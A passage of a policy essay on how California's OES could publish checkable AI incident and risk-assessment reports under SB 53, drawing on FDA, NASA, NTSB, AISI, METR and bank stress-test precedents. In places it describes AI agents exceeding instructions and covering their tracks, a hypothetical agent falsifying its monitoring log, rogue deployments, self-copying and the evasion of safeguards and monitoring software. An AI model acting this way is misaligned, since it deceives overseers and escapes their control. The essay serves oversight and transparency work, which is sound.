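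About 15 people at the FDA were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. Summaries were meant to reduce that work, but surgeons couldn't see them. When a surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the FDA's public database, MAUDE, and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 companies publicly filed 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

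The public reports could also mislead anyone who counted them. Under a related exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, a maker of pelvic mesh could file a single public report and send the FDA a spreadsheet listing as many as 1,175 injuries, which a count of the public reports would have shown as one. When companies lost their exemptions, their public totals rose sharply. Medtronic reported 1,000 surgical staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, and most of that increase probably came from the change in reporting rather than from staples becoming more dangerous.

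KFF published its investigation in March 2019. The FDA then told its advisers about 56,000 previously undisclosed stapler malfunctions from 2011 through 2018, which brought the total to nearly 110,000, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. The agency ended the summaries that year and released 5.7 million of the hidden records in June. It later put staplers in a higher-risk class, which gave it more control over them.

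Outsiders quickly used the records. KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research* reports that 44% of the devices in them were implants, compared with 10% in MAUDE, according to an analysis by Pharm3r, a data consulting firm. ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals, named misuse of surgical staplers as its top technology hazard of the year. But the records didn't include what had happened to the patients. For example, they could show that a breast implant had caused a "biocompatibility" problem, but not whether the patient had developed cancer.

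Manufacturers still had to report deaths publicly, and MAUDE contained more than 400 deaths linked to staplers since 2011. The FDA had the full figures throughout, yet it kept staplers in the same low-risk class as tongue depressors. A regulator with complete information may still not act, which is a good reason to let other people see enough to ask questions.

The FDA accepted summaries to save time on a huge number of reports about problems it thought it understood. That reason barely applies to AI, because OES will probably receive only a few reports, and many of them will describe problems that nobody understands yet.

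### The pilot survey that NASA withheld

NASA's reporting system for pilots can't show how often something goes wrong, because pilots choose whether to report. In 1997 NASA began the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) to measure this. Its researchers telephoned a sample of pilots and asked how much they had flown and what had gone wrong, usually in the previous 60 days, so the researchers could calculate how often each problem occurred. Between April 2001 and December 2004 they surveyed about 24,000 airline pilots and 5,000 pilots of private and business aircraft, according to AIN's *Under Pressure, NASA Will Release Pilot Safety Survey* (2007). The project cost $11.3 million.

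When the Associated Press requested the survey results under the federal public records law, NASA refused. In its letter, NASA warned that releasing them could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" airlines, according to AviationPros' *Airline Profits Not Valued More Than Safety, NASA Says*. An unnamed person familiar with the survey said pilots had reported at least twice as many near midair collisions as other government systems had recorded.

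The refusal became a scandal, and Congress intervened quickly. At a hearing on 31 October 2007, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, agreed to release the data by the end of the year, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Aviation Safety* (2007). *Statement of Michael D. Griffin* (2007) says he had learned of the refusal only the week before. SpaceNews reports that he disowned the letter's wording but maintained that NASA had a legal duty to protect the pilots' identities and companies' confidential information. NASA released a redacted version on New Year's Eve.

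The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to analyse the interviews. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) found that NASA had designed the project appropriately but that problems with the sample complicated any analysis. By then the newest interviews were more than four years old. According to Nextgov's *Air Safety Survey Back to Drawing Board* (2009), GAO thought the data might be useful for studying the past but would reveal little about the current safety of American airspace.

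A separate review, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), found that the sample included too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few pilots of small ones. The reviewers had to work from the same redacted data as the public. The flaws they found are a reason for caution about the claim that near collisions were twice as common as officially reported. Outside experts could have pointed out these flaws while NASA was still conducting interviews and could have corrected them.

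NASA doesn't regulate airlines, but it still withheld the survey partly to protect them. Keeping an agency separate from the regulator may encourage people to report to it, but won't necessarily make it willing to publish what it learns.

### Close calls before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, then examined records of earlier flights near the airport. Its preliminary report in March 2025 covered flights from October 2021 through December 2024.

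| What the NTSB counted | Number | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial flights arriving or departing | 944,179 | |
| A plane and a helicopter less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | One for every 62 flights |
| A plane and a helicopter less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 | One for every 11,000 flights, or about two a month |

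The close calls in the last row are much more alarming when counted as two a month at a single airport than as a rate per flight, which might have seemed reassuring. The location mattered too, because the FAA allowed helicopters to fly along the Potomac beneath the approach to one of the runways. There, a helicopter at its maximum permitted altitude could be only about 75 feet below a landing plane. Readers could not have learned this from a national total without locations.

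In January 2026 the NTSB concluded that the FAA had put the helicopter route too close to the approach, had failed to regularly review the route and the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of collision. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the controllers' heavy workload and several other causes. The contributing factors it listed included a lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and other organizations.

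The public couldn't see the data here, but the bigger problem was that the people who had it did not use it properly. SB 53 requires OES to review developers' incident reports but doesn't require it to look for patterns across them. OES could comply with the law by reading each report separately and filing it, and still miss that three developers had made the same mistake.

### Who could check OES

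Journalists and accident investigators exposed these three failures after the fact. A better arrangement would have somebody check OES's work routinely.

The Legislature is the obvious candidate to check the totals, because it receives the annual report. SB 53 also allows OES and the attorney general to send lawmakers individual incident reports, but does not require them to. A legislative committee could question OES officials in public, as the House committee questioned Griffin. Legislators would still need help to judge whether OES had classified a technical incident correctly, and they could not easily ask about a report if they didn't know it existed.

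The California State Auditor could provide that help. The Legislature's audit committee can ask this independent office to audit a state agency, and state law gives the auditor access to the agency's confidential records on condition that the auditor keeps them confidential. The auditor could count the reports in OES's files, compare the count with the published total, and read what OES had withheld, all without requiring developers to reveal anything new. The auditor would probably have to hire AI specialists for some of this work, but any careful person could check the count.

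Outside verifiers might find incidents that developers never reported, which neither the Legislature nor the auditor could easily do. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required third-party safety audits, according to CalMatters, but he has since signed two laws that begin to set up such a system. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, according to the Governor of California. The California Assembly's *SB 813*, a committee analysis, describes these organizations as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum requirements. The November recommendations would require independent testing and verification throughout a model's development and use.

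Verifiers with access to developers' logs could estimate how many incidents go unreported, using a method similar to the one biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose developers reported six incidents in a year, and verifiers who searched a sample of the logs found five, only two of which the developers had reported. The estimated reporting rate would be 40%, and the estimated total would be 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 incidents. With numbers this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%, so OES should publish the range along with the estimate. Publishing both would still be better than publishing only the number of reported incidents.

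Verifiers would check developers, though, not OES. If a rule sent their findings only to OES, the public would depend on OES as much as before.

Outside researchers could examine the categories OES chose, look for patterns it had missed and publish what they found. According to *NASA Air Safety Update* (Cowing, 2009), GAO shared NASA's concerns about pilots' confidentiality but noted that other agencies had developed ways to release sensitive data to suitable researchers. OES could let a few approved researchers read incident reports in a secure room and check their work for identifying details before publication. California would probably need to authorize this by law, because an agency that shows an exempt record to a member of the public can lose the right to withhold it from everyone else.

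It would also have to choose researchers carefully, since experts on AI policy often move between governments and companies. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works for OES, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. It could reasonably bar researchers from working for a developer for a year or two after they read that developer's reports.

The state auditor already exists and has access to the files, so it is the best choice for checking OES itself. Verifiers are better placed to find what is missing from those files.

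### What a checkable report would state

OES could make much of this checking possible by publishing a few more numbers. Singer and colleagues argue that California's earliest choices, including how it triages information about AI incidents, will shape how it manages risks for years. The first annual report will also be the baseline for every later comparison. The figures below are invented.

| What the report would state | Example | What readers could do with it |
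|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 14 from developers and 22 from the public | Ask why the public sent more than developers did |
| Reports reviewed | All 14 from developers and 9 from the public | See that OES left 13 unread |
| Results of the review | 8 of the 23 reports fell outside the definition, and the other 15 described 11 incidents | Follow how OES got from reports to incidents |
| Information withheld, and on what grounds | The causes of 3 incidents: 2 to protect trade secrets and 1 for public safety | Distinguish a cause OES withheld from one it never learned |
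| Definitions and counting rules | Repeats of one failure count as one incident until the developer fixes it | Apply the same rule to incidents they already know about |
| Changes since last year | A wider definition took effect; the old one would have given 4 incidents | Compare 4, not 11, with last year's total |
| Corrections to earlier years | Developers have since discovered 2 more incidents from last year | Avoid mistaking late discoveries for new incidents |

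SB 53's wording should allow OES to publish the table, because every line is anonymized and aggregated. Most of the grounds for withholding information would not apply, since reporting that OES withheld a trade secret does not reveal the secret. In a year with few reports, small numbers could identify a developer, so OES might have to combine some lines, but it could give the state auditor the full version.

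The report should also state how many developers told OES that they had nothing to report. SB 53 doesn't require developers to say so, which means OES can't distinguish a developer that searched its logs and found nothing from one that never looked. A yearly statement of what each developer searched would make a count of zero much more informative. An executive would also have to sign the statement, which might persuade Larkmoor's managers to check the logs first.

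OES could also let the people who file reports check its work, by giving each of them a reference number and later telling them whether it had reviewed their report and included it in the total. The university whose server Larkmoor's agent used would then find out if OES had left its report unread, and could complain to its legislator.

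## Whether risk assessments can be pooled as incidents are

An auditor can check a count of incidents because each one either met the definition or didn't. Risk assessments are judgements, and two companies can judge the same facts differently. If six developers each send OES an assessment, counting them shows only that all six submitted one.

A table of risk ratings would not show how well each rating is supported, as some of Anthropic's published assessments illustrate. In 2025 Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models to be "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In February 2026 it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was also very low. METR (2026) read that argument together with non-public material, and its original review concluded, "We do not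 think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

The method can also change the result within one company. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The models' benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own published figure was 1.7, because it left out unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees answering informal polls said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because one person's productivity doesn't measure the speed of a whole company. A developer that based its assessment on such a poll would look far more alarming than one that used benchmarks, even if both were progressing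 equally fast.

### What OES receives about internal use

According to Cal OES, large frontier developers file summaries of their internal-use risk through the same portal as incident reports, usually every three months. SB 53 lists four items for an incident report but none for a summary. Each developer chooses its own method for assessing this risk and must explain it in its published safety framework. One might estimate a probability, another might argue that its models lack some dangerous skill, and a third might write "low" without defining it.

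The act requires a summary of "any assessment", which leaves another gap. A developer that made no new assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarize, unless its own framework committed it to making one. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and an overconfident rating of "low" could easily qualify for that exemption.

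OES's annual report covers only incidents, and legislators might not see the summaries of risk assessments either. The text that Counsel Stack reproduces allows OES to send lawmakers incident reports and employees' reports, but doesn't mention sending the summaries. It also doesn't require OES to review the summaries, as it does with developers' incident reports. OES could perhaps publish a pooled account of them on its own initiative, since the act doesn't expressly forbid it. But OES must restrict access to the summaries, so a cautious official would want the Legislature's permission first.

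The public is missing more information than it would have been a few years ago, when developers worried mostly about models they had released. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, warned that risks are now emerging while models are still being developed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes this as one of several ways in which AI progress has moved faster than the practices for managing it.

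### How Britain pools its test results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a government can publish pooled findings from confidential work with developers. It had previously shared its results mostly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it released its first public overview. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents this overview as a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers.

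The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. It covers hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to work without supervision, safeguards, and effects on society. AISI does not name the models or companies in its own results, and when it has to compare two of them, it uses labels such as "Model B".

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
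|---|---|---|
| Success on hacking tasks suited to an apprentice | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models by summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to get past a model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

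AISI could combine these results because it ran the tests itself. It normally gave each model ten attempts at each task, so a score of 40% meant the same thing whichever company had built the model. OES can't combine the summaries in this way, because each developer will have tested its own models in its own way.

Many of AISI's charts show the best score that any model had reached by each date, not the average. This is sensible for dangerous abilities, since a criminal needs only one capable model. But readers also need to know how weak the worst safeguards are. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, and basic, widely available tricks worked on some recent ones. A hospital choosing a supplier could learn from the report that such models existed, but not whether the model it planned to buy was one of them.

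AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but in October 2026 its website still featured the first, which covers only models released by October 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since. AISI has continued to publish narrower studies, some of which name models. One found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, open-weight models that anyone can download, hack about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Publishing such results reveals little confidential information about open-weight models, because anyone can test them.

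### METR's report on four developers

METR has come closer to pooling risk assessments. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and then combine these assessments into a public one for the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first round, in February and March 2026. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models.

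Each company got a private report, and METR published a single report of over 300 pages on all four, according to the law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR. METR named the companies in the pool. They could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to its announcement, reposted as backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. They could not veto the report itself, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

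METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states its main conclusion about four AI companies as a group. It found that agents working inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. A legislator can use this warning without knowing which company did worst, but a customer of one of the four can't tell how far it applies to her supplier.

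METR also compared incidents from different companies by plotting them on a chart, with one axis for how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and another for what it had done to avoid getting caught. Some incidents came from published documents or METR's own tests, and companies had reported others to it privately. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the number at 44. The chart is more informative than a count because it separates clumsy shortcuts from careful cover-ups.

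The exercise worked partly because one evaluator, METR, questioned all four companies, which made their evidence more comparable than California's. But participation was voluntary, and the four did not include xAI or Amazon, although Amazon has piloted risk assessments with METR. SB 53 applies to every large frontier developer, so California has a more complete set of companies.

METR's November study covered only Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Pooling would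 not have solved this problem, because a competitor could use the details without knowing which company they came from.

### What bank regulators chose to publish

Bank regulators have a better way of making judgements comparable. In a stress test, they invent a severe recession, specifying how far house prices fall and unemployment rises, and estimate how each bank would fare. The result is a capital ratio, roughly the share of a bank's risk-adjusted assets that it could lose before its creditors lost anything. A bank that ends the recession at 9% is stronger than one that ends it at 5%, because both went through the same recession.

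Regulators still had to decide whose stress test results to publish. In May 2009 American regulators released results for each of the 19 largest banks. Ten needed more capital, a total of about $75 billion. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise from investors, so the public learned at the same time which banks were weak and that help was available.

European supervisors tested 22 banks that year and published only combined results. The banks could lose almost €400 billion over two years, but their overall capital ratio would stay above 8% and no bank's would fall below 6%. The 6% minimum was more reassuring than the overall ratio, which could have stayed above 8% even if one bank were close to failing. Investors could not tell which banks were closest to 6%.

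Europe switched to publishing stress test results by bank in July 2010. Seven of 91 banks failed. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but in November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks. Naming the banks had not helped investors much, because the test was too easy.

Economists who favour publishing each bank's results argue mainly from market discipline. If investors can see which bank has taken large risks, they will charge it more to borrow, which gives its managers a reason to be careful. Outsiders can also check whether the regulator has been too lenient.

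The main argument against disclosure goes back to Jack Hirshleifer (1971), who showed that information can do harm if it arrives before people have shared a risk. If everyone knew in January which houses would burn down that year, the owners of those houses could not buy insurance. Banks share risk by lending to one another when one runs short, and publishing a bank's bad stress test result could stop that lending. Goldstein and Sapra (2014) add that banks may choose investments that look good in the test instead of those that are best over time. But Goldstein and Leitner (2018) show that secrecy can also do harm in a crisis, when a regulator sometimes has to disclose something about individual banks before anyone will share risks with them.

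Hirshleifer's argument applies only weakly to AI. Developers don't depend on overnight loans from one another, and a "high" rating would not drain Larkmoor's cash within hours. The concern about gaming the test applies more strongly, because a developer that knew the test in advance could train a model to do well on it. Market discipline is also less reliable, since an escaped agent may harm people who never chose to deal with the developer.

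A bank regulator can keep a poor result secret and still order the bank to raise capital. SB 53 gives OES no comparable power to respond to an alarming summary, so if OES keeps the summary secret, possibly nobody will act on it. The emergency shutdown power that Newsom's advisers recommended in November would make confidentiality somewhat easier to defend.

### Five developers say "low" and one says "high"

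Suppose six large developers each rate the risk that their internal models will cause a catastrophe in the next year. Larkmoor, whose agent falsified its monitoring log in March, rates its risk "high", and the other five rate theirs "low". OES could pool the ratings in three ways.

| What OES publishes | What readers learn | What they can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Average: 1.3, where low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 3 | Ratings are mostly near the bottom of the scale | Whether anyone answered "high". Four "low" and two "medium" would give the same average |
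| Range: low to high | At least one developer gave each of these answers | How many did. Five "high" and one "low" would give the same range |
| Count: five low, none medium, one high | How all six answered | Who answered "high" and why, and whether "low" meant the same thing to all five |

The average is the worst of the three, partly because it depends on numbers that OES would have to make up. If OES scored "high" as 10 instead of 3, the average would be 2.5, although nobody's opinion had changed. The count is the most informative, but readers would try to work out which developer answered "high". The range protects Larkmoor a little better, because it doesn't reveal that only one developer gave that answer.

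It is easier to see why the highest rating matters if the words stand for probabilities. Suppose "low" means a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe during the year and "high" means 10%. The average is 1.75%. But a catastrophe at any of the six companies could harm everyone, so the public needs to know the chance of at least one. If the risks are independent, that is

1 − (0.999⁵ × 0.9) = 10.4%.

Nearly all of this comes from Larkmoor. If the other five eliminated their risk, the figure would fall only to 10%. If Larkmoor reduced its risk to "low", the figure would fall to 0.6%. A legislator with enough money to inspect one company should send the inspectors to Larkmoor, but she could not tell from the average that one company accounted for nearly all the risk. If the average were given as a probability, she could multiply it by six to get roughly the right total, but she could not do this with a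 verbal average such as "slightly above low".

Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in 1983, using an island whose residents each build a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest section, so the average height is a poor guide to whether the island will flood. An average is more useful for harms that stay with one company's customers. For example, an insurer covering all six developers against ordinary software failures could use an average to set its prices.

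The highest rating may not belong to the most dangerous developer, though. Larkmoor may have answered "high" because its engineer read the logs, while a competitor that never read its own logs answered "low". If one of the five "low" ratings should have been "high", the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19%, not 10.4%.

### What comparable summaries would need

Before risk assessments could be pooled, developers would have to answer the same questions. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three subjects that would suit the summaries: what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be hiding worse behaviour; whether its agents could get away with causing serious harm; and how much AI is speeding up its research. OES could add questions on these subjects to the portal's form, but the Legislature would probably have to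 require developers to answer them.

The answers would also need a common scale. "Low" should refer to something an outsider could observe, such as how long an agent could spend copying a model's weights out of the company before somebody stopped it. This shared scenario would work like the imaginary recession in a bank stress test. METR tried something similar for its spring report, when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model would. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the software had also read the researcher's notes. If evaluators repeated this at six companies, OES could publish the shortest and longest times to detection.

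The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, already compares developers on common indicators. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a company survey, an independent review panel and grading sheets in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later become formal standards, but isn't seeking to impose requirements. California could adopt whatever scale emerges, or require its own if developers can't agree.

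Each rating should come with a statement of how confident the developer is. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Uncertainty of this kind matters a great deal when the risk is small. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it has made a mistake and the true figure is 10%. Its overall estimate should be

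(0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 10%) = 0.6%,

which is about six times its headline rating. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the assessment is wrong.

For the same reason, OES should report how many ratings someone outside the company has checked. A summary such as "five low, one high; outside evaluators reviewed three and disagreed with one" is much more useful than the ratings alone. SB 53 already requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a newly released model, and it could require the same for internal models. The evaluators would need to be independent and able to keep secrets. METR accepts no money from AI companies, although it does use their models for free. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model,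 and they refer to it by a codename.

OES could learn more by pooling the reasons for the ratings as well. METR found in the spring that the most advanced models did their hardest reasoning in ordinary language, so a monitor that reads this reasoning was likely to work. Suppose five of the six developers rate their risk "low" mainly for this reason. OES could publish that fact without revealing anything about a particular company, and it would show that the five ratings were not really independent. If a new training method made the models' reasoning unreadable, all five ratings could become wrong at the same time.
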